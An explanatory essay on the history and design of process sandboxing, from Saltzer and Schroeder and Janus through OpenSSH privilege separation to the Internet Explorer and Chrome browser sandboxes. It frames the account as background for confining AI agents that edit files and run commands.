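# Process sandboxing: how software exploitation spread it, and what carries over to AI agents

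## What a sandbox does, and how to tell why one was adopted

A sandbox is an enforced limit on what a running program can do, and it holds even if an attacker takes over the program. Web browsers run pages in sandboxes, phones run apps in them, and cloud companies use them to keep customers' programs apart on shared machines. Makers of AI systems that edit files and run commands now confine those systems with the same mechanisms. A sandbox limits what an attacker gains by exploiting a flaw in the software, but it doesn't fix the flaw.

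### A malicious image, with and without a sandbox

In August 2025 Apple fixed a flaw in the code that its phones, tablets and computers use to read images. GCVE's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025), a public record of the flaw, describes an out-of-bounds write, in which a malicious image could make the code store data outside the memory reserved for it. Apple knew of a report that someone had used the flaw against specific people. According to Quarkslab's *patch analysis of Apple iOS CVE 2025 43300*, the attacks reportedly needed no click from the victim, and the attackers may have used a flaw in WhatsApp to deliver the image.

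A flaw of this kind, which lets an attacker make software do something it should not, is called a vulnerability. The image file that uses it is an exploit. In the simplest version, the file's header gives a width and a height, and the decoder (the code that turns the file into pixels) reserves memory to match. The file then supplies more data than will fit. If the decoder fails to check, the extra data overwrites whatever is next in memory, which may include an address the program will later jump to. An attacker who controls that address can make the program run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Modern systems have defenses against each step, but an attacker who gets past them has code running inside the image viewer.

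How much the attacker can do with that depends on the viewer's rights. A running program is a process, and the operating system keeps its memory separate from that of other programs. To reach anything outside that memory, such as a file or the network, a process must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A traditional desktop kernel decides such requests mainly by the user account under which the process runs. The viewer runs under the user's own account, so the attacker's code can read the user's letters and saved passwords, send them to a server, and install something that starts at the next login. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) says that a subverted Unix program has "all the privileges of the account". Security engineers use the term ambient authority for rights that a program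 has merely because of where it runs and can use for any purpose.

The viewer needed very little of this to show a picture, only the contents of one file and a window to draw in. The principle of least privilege is that a program should hold only the rights its task needs. Glycin, the image library used by the standard image viewer in the Linux desktop environment GNOME, comes close to this. It runs the decoder in a separate process. The viewer's side opens the file and streams its contents to the decoder over a socket, a channel between processes. The decoder returns the pixels in a block of memory, which glycin seals against later changes.

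Most of glycin's decoders are written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but those for AVIF, HEIC and JPEG XL still rely on C++ code. If the malicious image reaches a glycin decoder and the exploit works, the attacker controls that decoder completely.

| What the attacker's code attempts | What happens in glycin's Linux sandbox |
|---|---|
| Read the user's letters or keys | The sandbox contains only the parts of the file system that the decoder needs |
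| Alter a program or a startup file | Those parts are read-only |
| Send data to a server | The decoder has no direct network access |
| Read passwords from environment variables, the settings that a process inherits | glycin passes none of them in |
| Make an unusual system call in order to attack the kernel | A filter refuses every call that is not on a list |
| Use up the computer's memory | The process hits a fixed limit |
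| Return a false picture | This works |
| Spy on other pictures in the same decoder process | This can work |

The last row follows from glycin's choice to reuse decoder processes. Version 2.0.1 started a new process for every image file. Later versions start one for each type of decoder, let it serve several requests at once and stop it after 30 idle seconds, so a hijacked decoder may also be handling other people's photographs. SVG drawings can refer to neighbouring files, so glycin also gives the SVG decoder access to the image's folder. On systems other than Linux there is no sandbox, because the decoders run inside the application.

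An image decoder is easy to confine because it only takes in bytes and returns pixels. Many other programs have to open files or fetch pages while they run, so designers add a broker, a more trusted process that checks requests and carries them out. The sandboxed process sends a message such as "open this file for reading". The broker checks the request against its policy and, if the policy permits it, opens the file itself and returns the result. In OpenSSH, the remote-login software, the broker is called the "monitor", and in Chrome it was originally called the "browser kernel".

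Even with a broker in place, an attacker inside the sandbox can do anything the policy permits. If the policy lets a document reader open every file in the home folder, the attacker can read them all, even though the sandbox is working as designed. Going further requires a sandbox escape, usually through a second exploit against the broker or the kernel. The broker must therefore treat every message from the sandbox as hostile.

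### Where the boundary lies and what it has to trust

Glycin's decoder shares a kernel with everything else on the machine. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains how Amazon's engineers weighed this arrangement against two others when choosing how to separate their cloud customers' programs.

With a shared kernel, the confined code makes its system calls to the same kernel that protects everyone else. Process sandboxes work this way, and so do Linux containers, which give a group of processes its own view of files, users and network. An exploitable bug in the kernel code behind any permitted call can let the confined code escape. A filter can shorten the list of permitted calls, but it breaks programs that need the missing ones. Agache and colleagues report that a trivial Linux program uses 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu 15.04 needs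 224. A short list is therefore practical for an image decoder but not for a cloud service that has promised to run whatever its customers upload.

A language runtime, the software that executes programs in a given language, can draw the boundary inside a single process. This requires trusting the language's own machinery. *safeL4* (2026), a paper on operating systems built this way, attributes the isolation to the type system, the rules that stop a program from treating a number as a memory address. WebAssembly, a portable code format that began in browsers, is a widely used example. By default its programs cannot interact with anything outside, as *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains, and the runtime supplies any access they get. That access is a weak spot because runtimes do not effectively limit how much of the system's resources a program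 consumes, according to *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025). Agache and colleagues also warn that code sharing a process with its neighbours is more exposed to attacks such as Spectre, which infer secrets from side effects of the processor's work.

The remaining option gives each workload its own kernel inside a virtual machine. The design treats that kernel as untrusted, so confined code that takes it over is still contained. Isolation depends on the processor's virtualization hardware, the host kernel's support for it, and the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the simulated devices. QEMU, a common monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can itself need up to 270 different system calls. Amazon wrote Firecracker, a monitor with about 50,000 lines, to run microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped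 down to what a cloud workload needs. Each microVM adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead and starts running the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds.

Real products mix these designs. Google's gVisor, which Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) compared with Firecracker, places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. There is also no fixed ranking. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for AI coding agents on Macs, treats containers as weaker than microVMs but does not rank microVMs against Seatbelt, the policy system in Apple's kernel, because the answer depends on the attacker. A shared kernel may be enough for a decoder that is permitted very few system calls.

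### The early designs

Almost none of this is new. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers, including least privilege. They argued for least privilege mostly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong.

Three of the other principles recur in nearly every sandbox. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access. Economy of mechanism means keeping the checking code small enough to inspect line by line. Fail-safe defaults means listing what the system permits and refusing everything else. This makes a designer's mistakes easier to discover, because somebody complains when a missing permission stops a legitimate program from working, whereas a missing prohibition goes unnoticed until an attacker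 finds it.

The paper also describes the hardware that keeps processes apart. In the simplest form, a register holds the start and length of the memory that the current program may use. The processor checks every memory reference against that register, and only a privileged "supervisor" program, now called a kernel, can change it.

A few years later, Unix gained a cruder tool, the system call chroot, which changes which folder a process treats as the top of the file system and hides everything outside it. *Chroot Origins*, a blog post that compares the old source code, traces the call to the 7th Edition of Unix, from 1979, though it is often credited to Bill Joy at Berkeley in 1982. Chroot makes a poor sandbox. The Linux manual's *chroot(2)* page warns against using it for any security purpose, because files that are already open stay open and a process with full administrator rights can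 escape with three short commands. Only a privileged process can call chroot, which is awkward for a program meant to run with fewer privileges.

The word "sandboxing" became popular through a paper about unreliable add-ons. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, wanted a database to load modules from other programmers without letting a bug in one of them corrupt the rest. Separate processes would have done the job, but slowly. On one test machine a round trip between processes took about 205 microseconds, against 1.1 for their method. They kept everything in one process and rewrote the module's code, adding two instructions before each write or jump whose target they could not verify in advance:

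safe address = (address AND mask) OR segment

The AND clears the leading digits of the address, and the OR sets them to those of the module's own memory. If the module is assigned the addresses that begin with 2A (in hexadecimal), a stray write to 7F001234 goes to 2A001234 instead, where it can damage only the module.

This slowed programs by about 4% on average. The basic version did not restrict reading, and adding that restriction raised the slowdown to about 22% on one machine and 18% on the other. So the basic version contained bugs well but would have done little to stop a module from spying on other data. To make system calls, a module had to go through trusted "arbitration code", which acted as a broker by checking whether each call was safe.

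Goldberg and colleagues moved the word closer to its present meaning. Their program Janus confined the viewers that 1990s browsers launched for pictures, video and PostScript documents, because they feared that a malicious file could take over the viewer. Janus used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to pause the viewer at a system call, examine the request and allow or abort it. It refused anything that no rule allowed. Janus checked a file when the viewer opened it but not during later reads and writes, and tests showed no significant slowdown. Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, while Ghostscript, one of the programs it confined, had more than 60,000. Running the image viewer xv inside Janus took only one line in a settings file. Goldberg and colleagues saw the browser itself as the obvious next program to confine, though it would need far broader rights, especially to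 the network.

By then the term had several meanings. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* (Maass et al., 2016) found 101 candidate papers at five leading conferences, of which 49 used the word and only 14 defined it clearly enough to classify. Some definitions were about isolation and others about enforcing rules. Maass and colleagues combined the two, defining a sandbox as an "encapsulation mechanism that is used to impose a security policy on software components". They preferred "encapsulation" to "isolation" because sandboxed parts usually have to work with the rest of the system, as glycin's decoder does with the viewer.

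They also observed that the sandboxes in everyday products made little use of decades of research. Eight years later *SoK (2024)*, a survey of 211 research systems and 61 mainstream ones that divide software into compartments, still described adoption as inconsistent. A good idea was evidently not enough to get a sandbox into a product, since Janus ran an image viewer in a sandbox in 1996 and GNOME didn't have a sandboxed one until 2023.

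### Four dates for each product

It is tempting to explain each sandbox by whichever attack made the news before it. Four dates make that explanation easier to check:

1. when someone designed the mechanism;
2. when the vendor first shipped it in the product;
3. when it was on by default;
4. when users could no longer switch it off.

The dates can be years apart, and an attack can explain only what came after it. The known attacks on the same product and the reasons the vendor gave at the time belong alongside these dates. Privately reported vulnerabilities and attacks on competitors don't count as attacks on the product, although both may worry the vendor.

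Adoption is incident-driven if the vendor sandboxed its product because that product had been attacked. Showing this requires evidence that the attacks came first and some sign, preferably in the vendor's own words, that they prompted the decision. Adoption is foresight if it came before the product had suffered the attacks that the sandbox contains. It is a platform mandate if the owner of an operating system, app store or cloud service requires a program to be sandboxed to run there, whatever the program's own history.

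Glycin is a small test case. *Making GNOME's GdkPixbuf Image Loading Safer* (GNOME, 2025) reports that when work began on the new image viewer, a maintainer of the old image library asked the viewer's developer to avoid that library if at all possible. According to the post, this was before the 2023 discovery of a flaw in WebP image code that let attackers run code remotely. The viewer and glycin appeared in 2023, with the sandbox on by default. In June 2025, the old library's unsandboxed decoders were still enabled by default for programs that used it, and GNOME hoped to disable them on Linux soon. The fourth date, when the sandbox can no longer be turned off, is missing because GNOME's *decoder* checklist for the project includes an option to disable it.

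GNOME's stated reason for adopting the sandbox was the long record of memory errors in code that reads file formats. GNOME mentions the WebP flaw but no attack on its own users, so on this evidence the sandbox was a precaution, informed by the many problems others had already had.

The categories can overlap, because a product may reach each date for a different reason. A vendor might build a sandbox out of caution, leave it optional because it breaks things, and turn it on for everyone the month after an attack, so each date has to be classified separately. The classification can also depend on whose decision it describes. If a phone maker sandboxes every app before any malicious app has appeared, the phone maker is acting with foresight, but the app's developer is complying with a mandate. "Foresight" can only mean that no earlier attack is known, because attackers may exploit a zero-day,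 a vulnerability they know about before the maker has a fix, for a long time before anyone else notices.

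## Privilege separation in network servers: OpenSSH

Unlike an image decoder, which can work with almost no rights, a login server needs nearly all of them. Traditional Unix lets only the administrator's account, called root or the superuser, listen on low-numbered network ports, read the stored password hashes, and start a program under another user's name. So servers for mail, file transfer and remote login used to run as root, and the same process parsed whatever strangers sent it. A memory error in the parser could let a stranger take control of the whole machine without a password.

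Sendmail, the dominant mail server of the 1980s and 1990s, was notorious for this. The Morris worm of 1988 spread partly through it, and researchers kept finding holes in it through the 1990s. Two replacements from that decade, Daniel J. Bernstein's qmail and Wietse Venema's Postfix, divide the work among small programs with separate privileges, so the program that receives mail from strangers isn't the one that writes to users' mailboxes. By June 2002 the Linux distribution Owl had privilege-separated servers for mail, FTP and Telnet. SSH had been its only Internet service without such a server, according to Solar Designer's *Upcoming OpenSSH vulnerability* (2002).

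SSH, the protocol for encrypted remote login, was harder to divide. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) explain in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that its server needs special rights throughout a session. It uses its private key whenever the two sides renew their encryption keys, and it needs root to create a terminal for the user. An outside tool such as Janus can't detect whether a user has logged in, so it would have to permit everything a logged-in user might do. Provos and colleagues therefore built the division into OpenSSH, the free SSH implementation from the OpenBSD project.

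### The monitor and the child

OpenSSH's server, sshd, forks a copy of itself to handle each connection. That copy used to keep root privileges for the whole connection. With privilege separation, the copy becomes the monitor and forks a child, which handles everything that arrives from the network.

The child uses chroot to make an empty directory the top of its file system, then switches to a user ID that nothing else on the machine uses. Giving up root also blocks the usual method of escaping a chroot.

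A socket connects the monitor and the child. Each request starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit type. The monitor looks up the type in a table, which gives the function that answers the request and any conditions, such as that the request is valid only once. At first the monitor accepts only the two requests that the key exchange needs, then only the username check, then requests for all the login methods. A separate table applies after login. If the child sends a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down.

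A password login under version 2 of the protocol goes like this:

1. The client connects. The child needs some numbers for the key exchange from a file that it can't open, so the monitor reads the file and returns them.
2. The client wants proof that it has reached the right server. The child sends the monitor a hash of the exchange and gets back a signature. The private key never crosses the socket.
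3. Encryption starts and the client sends a username. The monitor looks it up, remembers it and reports whether it is valid. If it isn't, the login carries on, but every attempt fails.
4. The client sends a password. The child passes it on, and the monitor checks it and records the result.
5. The child exports the state of the connection and exits. The monitor forks a new child, which switches to the user's account and picks up the session.
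6. The user needs a terminal. The monitor opens one and passes the new child its file descriptor, the handle through which a process uses an open file.

In Unix descriptor passing, the monitor attaches the descriptor to a control message, and the kernel adds a matching entry to the child's table of open files. The child can then use that terminal, but this does not let it open another.

The handover in step 5 was difficult because Unix has no portable way for an ordinary process to change its user, so one child has to exit and another has to continue the session. The new child needs the secret keys, the packet counters, any buffered data and the compression state. Most of this is passed in packed form, and the new child unpacks it so that corrupted data can't harm the monitor. The compression state was harder to pass on because the zlib library treats the whole session as one stream. Its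 dictionary depends on everything sent so far and contains memory addresses. Provos and colleagues made zlib keep its data in memory shared with the monitor, where the addresses stay the same after the first child exits.

They also considered keeping the first child alive to do the encryption and starting a second for the user's shell. That would have removed the need to export anything, but every login would have needed an extra process and more copying. They saw little security benefit, since someone who has logged in can already run commands. Sun's SSH team agreed with the concept but not the design, and wrote up an alternative.

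### An attack on the child

An older hole in sshd was an integer overflow in the code that checked SSH-1 packets for the "CRC32 compensation attack". An unauthenticated attacker could use it to become root. With privilege separation, the overflow happens in the child process, so the attacker only gets control of a process confined to an empty, read-only directory.

Attacker code running in a child process can't interfere with other programs, because they run under other user IDs. It can't interfere with the children serving other clients either, because only root can send signals to a process that has given up root. It can falsely report that the login succeeded, but the monitor relies on its own record. If it requests a password check before the key exchange has finished, the monitor shuts down. The attacker can still send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor, so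 Provos and colleagues wanted few request types and strict checks on each.

The paper acknowledges that a compromised child can still make network connections, which other machines may trust because of their source address, and can waste processor time and memory. The design also assumes that the kernel's system calls are secure. A footnote gives an exception, a bug in OpenBSD's select call that had let attackers run code inside the kernel.

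### How much it contained

Provos and colleagues counted the lines of code in OpenSSH and its encryption and compression libraries. About 17,600 lines, or 68%, no longer ran with privilege, and 8,400 still did. In OpenSSH's own code, 25% of lines were still privileged. The researchers reasoned that if bugs are spread evenly, two thirds of new ones won't lead to root access. They called this a "back of the envelope analysis", and the estimate is rough because bugs aren't spread evenly and attackers can reach some lines much more easily than others.

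Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH required changing about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. On a 1.13 GHz laptop, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds with privilege separation and 0.767 without it, and sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.994 seconds with it and 1.989 without. Both differences are within the measurement error.

They then went through five known flaws, all of which could give an attacker root in the undivided server.

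| Flaw | Does the attacker need to log in? | What the attacker gets with separation |
|---|---|---|
| CRC32 attack detector | No | The confined child |
| zlib compression library | No | The confined child |
| Challenge-response login | No | The confined child |
| Channel code | Yes | The rights of the user who logged in |
| Kerberos ticket passing | Yes | The rights of the user who logged in |

The challenge-response and Kerberos flaws are better evidence for privilege separation than earlier attacks because nobody on the project knew of them when Provos and Friedl wrote the code. A designer can always show that a new defense would have stopped attacks that were already known. The challenge-response flaw was also a public test of the design, three months after the design's release.

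### June 2002

The developers wrote the code quickly. According to the log in the Center for Information Technology Integration's *Privilege Separated OpenSSH* (2002), the part that runs before login was working by 11 March, and the whole design was in OpenBSD's source code by 18 March. In *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, Provos called it a "little project" that had distracted him from his dissertation proposal. He wanted to limit the damage from bugs, including those in third-party libraries, and the zlib hole had become public that month. Kevin Steves (2002), one of the developers, wrote that they began adapting the code for systems other than OpenBSD on 21 March.

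In *Upcoming OpenSSH vulnerability*, dated 24 June, OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt (2002), announced a security hole without describing it. He was working on it with the security company ISS and planned to publish the details the following week. Version 3.3, released a few days earlier, did not fix the bug, but he told everyone to install it and turn on privilege separation, because that would prevent the bug from being exploited. He wrote that only about 2,500 of sshd's roughly 27,000 lines would still run as root. The later paper's count of 8,400 included libraries.

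De Raadt also attacked the vendors of other operating systems, who he said had ignored his requests for help. He said that Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer, had replied that "many people dont trust you theo". The only vendor de Raadt spared was Solar Designer, whose operating system, Owl, had version 3.3 on its download servers with privilege separation enabled by that Monday.

Replies on the developers' mailing list were less enthusiastic. Steve VanDevender (2002), who ran servers on Tru64 UNIX, couldn't rely on separation there and wanted a patch for the actual bug. The many bug reports that week convinced him that the feature wasn't ready for production. Ben Lindstrom had defended the delay by asking whether people would rather have the patch and the exploit immediately, or wait a few days so that perhaps 70% of those following along could be "semiprotected". Damien Miller (2002), another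 OpenSSH developer, said that ever since separation appeared in the builds, he had been warning people it would become the default, and that a couple of people had tested it, none of them vendors.

VanDevender answered that complaint by saying that vendors had lacked a major incentive to help earlier. His doubts about the platform also proved justified, since OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2005) still lists Tru64 among four systems that supported privilege separation only before login. Separation at that stage would have contained the challenge-response bug.

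The secrecy caused a separate quarrel. De Raadt defended it, arguing that naming the feature would have pointed every exploit writer to about 400 of 27,000 lines. Jason Thorpe (2002), in *OpenSSH Priv Sep and Remote Exploit?*, replied that administrators had panicked and rushed to upgrade when changing one line in a settings file would have protected them. Makers of embedded devices, who couldn't easily upgrade, were left exposed if the details leaked. Both had a point, but Thorpe's remedy would have worked on every platform, even where privilege separation failed to work.

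De Raadt's timetable lasted two days, until ISS published its advisory on 26 June. Jose Nazario (2002) reported in *OpenSSH Vulns (new?) Priv seperation* that the bug was in the challenge-response code and that version 3.4 fixed it. OpenBSD changed its website to admit one remote hole in its default installation in nearly six years.

In the same discussion, a participant asked why anyone should care about holes in a process locked in an empty directory with no way to become root. Michal Zalewski (2002), a security researcher, answered that the attacker would still be on the machine and could try local kernel bugs or attack other systems from it. He added that chroot separates file systems but doesn't necessarily restrict communication between processes. Filipe Almeida (2002) worried about intranets that the server could reach and about theft of its private keys. The monitor's interface returns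 only signatures, which should protect the keys, but the server must also remove them from the child's memory, because a forked process begins with a copy of its parent's memory.

### From default to compulsory

In the week of the announcement, Steves (2002) described privilege separation in *README.privsep* as "now enabled by default". The undisclosed vulnerability may have hurried the release, which Solar Designer called "rushed", but Miller's warnings show that the change was already planned.

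This makes OpenSSH a qualified case of foresight. Attackers were exploiting the CRC32 flaw on real servers by late 2001, so the developers had seen what a hole in sshd could do. But Provos gave undiscovered bugs as his reason for the design and didn't mention those attacks. The challenge-response flaw can't explain the design, which was already three months old when the developers received a private report of the flaw.

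Users could switch separation off for another 15 years, until the developers retired the setting in March 2017 with OpenSSH's *release 7.5* (2017). The change caused trouble for people who ran a personal copy of sshd without root. Corinna Vinschen (2017), in *Announce*, passed on a report from a user whose server wouldn't start because the special "sshd" account didn't exist. People could still disable separation by editing the source code until version 9.8, in 2024, according to FreeBSD's copy of the release notes.

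By 2017 the child had also run in a stricter sandbox by default for almost five years. The sandbox partly answers Zalewski, because its filter on system calls (seccomp on Linux, pledge on OpenBSD) leaves less of the kernel to attack. The protection still varies by platform. On Linux, sshd logged an error and carried on if the filter failed to start, until OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) made that failure fatal. Three months later OpenSSH (2026) reported that sandboxing no longer works in builds for the newest macOS, because Apple had removed the interface it used.

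According to the same notes, the process that serves a logged-in user had kept root privileges since 2002 on a few old systems that can't pass file descriptors, such as QNX 6. Users could exploit this to get around limits on their accounts, for instance by listening on low-numbered ports. The developers disabled the affected features and plan to drop support for those systems.

### A hole in the privileged part

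Privilege separation doesn't protect against memory errors in the code that still runs as root. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes such an error in sshd. If a client hasn't logged in after 120 seconds, a timer interrupts sshd and runs a routine that writes to the log. On Linux with the common C library glibc, writing to the log can involve allocating memory. If the timer goes off while sshd is already allocating memory, the routine may use records of free memory that are only half updated, and a well-prepared attacker can exploit that to run code as root.

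On a 32-bit Debian 12 virtual machine, Qualys needed about 10,000 tries on average to hit the right moment, and six to eight hours to get root. It had not finished an exploit for 64-bit systems. The developers had fixed the same flaw in 2006, but a change to the logging code in October 2020 accidentally removed that fix.

The attack also shows why the number of privileged lines of code is a poor measure of risk. Qualys timed the interruption to occur in the code that parses a client's public key. The child parses the key and sends it to the monitor, which parses it again with full privileges. The attacker's data therefore reached the privileged code during an ordinary login attempt.

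Miller (2024), in *Splitting sshd*, announced on 17 May that he had begun dividing sshd into separate programs. Qualys first contacted the developers about this flaw on 19 May, so the flaw did not prompt the division. The division did help with the repair, which moved the unsafe logging into the process that listens for connections, where no timer interrupts it.

Before version 9.8, the listener, the monitor and the child were all copies of one program. In version 9.8, a small listener starts a separate program, sshd-session, for each connection, but the monitor and the child were still copies of sshd-session. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* moved the login code into another program, sshd-auth, whose memory is entirely separate from that of the code serving the rest of the connection. Miller (2024), in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*, planned to keep splitting the server until no process inherits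 another's memory and the processes share very little code. The developers have also reduced the amount of code a client can reach before logging in. Since OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026), the server checks whether it accepts a key's type before parsing the key.

Privilege separation doesn't help when the privileged code runs exactly as written but gives the wrong result, as happened in November 2026. Accounts that should never accept a password have an asterisk in place of the stored hash. sshd still hashes any password offered for them, so that its response time doesn't reveal which usernames exist. Markovic (2026) explains in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* that musl, the C library in Alpine Linux, won't hash passwords longer than 256 bytes and returns an asterisk to signal the failure. That asterisk matched the stored one, so sshd let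 the client in, even as root. In the 2003 design, the monitor decides whether to accept the password, so an attacker doesn't need to take over the child.

The first attack that Markovic reports came less than nine hours after the flaw became public. The OpenSSH developers had released a workaround a day after learning of the problem. In his announcement, which Hansteen (2026) reproduces in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released*, Miller called long embargoes dangerous because AI agents had rediscovered other bugs, sometimes within hours. He told administrators of affected systems to turn off password logins immediately, the kind of one-line advice that Thorpe had wanted in 2002.

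## Browser sandboxes: Internet Explorer, Chrome, Safari and Firefox

A browser fetches dozens of strangers' files per page, while a login server such as sshd waits for strangers to connect. The browser also parses those files with far more code than sshd contains. In the mid-2000s, the major browsers did all this in one process that had all the rights of the user's account, which on Windows XP was usually an administrator's account.

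### Infection by visiting a page

In a drive-by download, a web page installs a program on the visitor's computer without asking. By 2007 the usual attack went like this:

1. The attacker breaks into an ordinary website, often through a flaw in its forum software, and adds an invisible frame to its pages.
2. The visitor's browser loads the frame, and a series of servers redirects it to a script.
3. The script exploits a flaw in the browser or in one of its plug-ins, such as a media player.
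4. The exploit downloads a program and starts it.

Home routers and firewalls had made it harder to attack people's computers directly, but they didn't stop a browser from connecting to a malicious server.

*A Crawler based Study of Spyware in the Web* (Moshchuk et al., 2006) was an early measurement of how often web pages exploited browser flaws to install spyware. The researchers loaded 45,000 pages in an unpatched Internet Explorer 6 and set it to refuse every security prompt, so that spyware could only get in through a flaw. In May 2005, 690 pages (1.5%) installed spyware this way. In October, 0.2% of a fresh sample did. The researchers suggested automatic patching, anti-spyware tools and lawsuits as possible reasons for the drop, but couldn't say which had contributed. They also tested Firefox, which then had about 8% of the market against Internet Explorer's 83%, and found no page that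 exploited a flaw in it.

Google then searched on a much larger scale. Niels Provos, who had designed OpenSSH's privilege separation, was by then working there. In *The Ghost In The Browser* (2007), Provos, McNamee and colleagues examined about 4.5 million web addresses over the year from March 2006 and found 450,000 that launched drive-by downloads. A filter had already picked out the suspicious pages from several billion, so these figures don't give a rate for the whole web. Some of the pages had been harmless for years. One site had used a free visitor counter since 2002, and in 2006 the counter began sending exploits to every visitor. A single visit to a hacked forum left the test computer running more than 50 malicious programs.

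From January to October 2007, Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues found more than 3 million malicious addresses on about 180,000 sites (*All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us*, 2008). Roughly 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one of them. The test machines ran an unpatched Internet Explorer, so these figures show how often people came near an attack, not how many computers attackers infected.

### Internet Explorer 7: no writing, but plenty of reading

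In June 2005, before any of the Google figures, Franco's *Clarifying Low-Rights IE* described Microsoft's response, a feature that would limit the damage from flaws in Internet Explorer. Microsoft renamed it Protected Mode and released it with Windows Vista, which reached businesses in November 2006 and consumers in January 2007. Internet Explorer 7 also ran on Windows XP, but without Protected Mode, because XP lacked the necessary mechanism.

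Windows Vista gives every process an integrity level of low, medium, high or system. Files and settings have levels too, and Vista treats unlabeled ones as medium. The levels directly restrict ambient authority because, by default, a process can't write to anything above its own level, even if the same user owns both.

Internet Explorer ran at the low level. It could write to little besides its own cache, cookies, history and temporary files, which were kept in special low-level folders. An exploit could therefore no longer put a program in the Startup folder or change the home page. Two brokers handled tasks that needed more access, as Friedman explained in *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* (2006). One ran at the medium level and saved files where the user wanted them. The other ran at the high level and installed ActiveX controls, the add-ons that let web pages run native Windows code.

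Installed add-ons ran in the same low-level process as the page. Many had been built to write anywhere, so Microsoft added a compatibility layer that redirected some of their writes. If a toolbar tried to add a line to a file in the user's profile, the layer copied the file to a shadow folder and changed the copy. From then on, the toolbar read the changed copy, while everything else still read the original.

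Internet Explorer's Protected Mode on Windows Vista didn't stop a hijacked browser from reading the user's documents and sending them away. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* acknowledges this and adds that the low-integrity process could also log in to other network services as the user. Microsoft allowed the browser to read files for convenience, because people upload pictures and a completely isolated browser couldn't read them. But the browser only needed the pictures the user had chosen, and a broker process could have handed over just those, as Chrome's did two years later.

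Tomonaga (2015), in *Protected Mode in Internet Explorer*, examined what malware could do at the low integrity level and found that it could read a protected file but not change it. He concluded that Protected Mode helps to stop malware from surviving a restart but is weak against data theft, and pointed to a stricter successor, Enhanced Protected Mode. But the original design suited the attacks of its time. Of the spyware that Moshchuk's group caught exploiting browser flaws in 2005, most hijacked browser settings or showed advertisements, and none logged keystrokes.

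Microsoft's *IE7 Security in Brief* presents Protected Mode as a response to customers who wanted more separation between the browser and Windows. The technical documentation instead cites attacks on Internet Explorer and other browsers, and assumes that an attacker already controls the browser process. Because real attacks on Internet Explorer came first, Protected Mode is a case of incident-driven adoption. Users could still turn it off, and Microsoft's *Application Compatibility* lists doing so as a quick fix for broken sites, marked "not recommended".

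### How Chrome divided the browser

Google released Chrome as a beta for Windows in September 2008, with a sandbox switched on. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes the design and compares it to privilege separation in sshd. The rendering engine, or renderer, turns a page's code into a picture. It runs in the sandbox, with roughly one process per tab. The browser kernel is the broker and has all the user's rights.

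| Sandboxed renderer | Browser kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|
| HTML, CSS and XML parsing | Cookies, history and saved passwords | Parsing of web addresses |
| JavaScript | Windows and the address bar | Parsing of Unicode text |
| Image decoding | Network connections and encryption | |
| Regular expressions | Disk cache and downloads | |
| Page layout and drawing | Clipboard | |

The renderer does most of the parsing because so many past flaws were in parsers. For example, the browser kernel displays each site's small tab icon in its own window, but it doesn't decode the image. It downloads the file without parsing it, has a renderer decode it into plain pixels, and copies those to the screen. Decoding the icon in the kernel would be simpler, but this way an attacker who exploits a flaw in the image decoder captures only a renderer.

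The browser kernel also reads the headers of web responses and decompresses their contents. Both come from untrusted websites, but moving this work out of the kernel would have slowed the browser and complicated the network code. The kernel draws JavaScript's alert boxes while the renderer draws drop-down menus, only because of how the code had developed.

The browser kernel, which served as the broker, had about 700,000 lines of code, and the renderer had about a million. The broker was more than 80 times the size of OpenSSH's privileged part and far too large to inspect line by line, so its designers tried to keep the set of requests it accepted simple.

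Uploading a file shows how a request crosses the boundary:

1. The user clicks a page's upload button, and the renderer asks the browser kernel for a file.
2. The kernel, not the page, opens the window in which the user picks one.
3. The user picks a photo. The kernel treats this as permission and records that this renderer may upload this file.
4. If the renderer asks to upload anything else, the kernel refuses.

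The browser doesn't ask for confirmation, because the user has already shown what they want by choosing the file. Dragging a file onto the page has the same effect. The permission is broader than necessary, since it applies to everything running in that renderer until the process ends, and the renderer may be showing more than one site.

The kernel handles other requests in a similar way. It saves downloads only in a designated folder and refuses risky names such as Desktop.ini, which can change how Windows treats a folder. It fetches web addresses for any renderer but refuses most addresses that point to the user's disk. It also receives keystrokes first and forwards them only if the user is typing into the page.

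### The sandbox on Windows

These checks are useful only if a hijacked renderer can't bypass the browser kernel. The Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains the three existing Windows features that Chrome's developers used to build the sandbox.

Every Windows process has an access token that lists its user, the user's groups and any special privileges. Files and many other objects carry a list of who may use them, and Windows checks the token against that list whenever a process tries to open one. Chrome strips the renderer's token of its privileges, disables its groups and makes it a restricted token, which contains a second list of identities. Windows then checks each request twice, once using the token's normal identities and once using the second list, and both checks must succeed. Chrome puts only the "NULL user" on the second list. Nobody grants the NULL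 user access to anything, so the second check practically always fails, even for files the real user owns.

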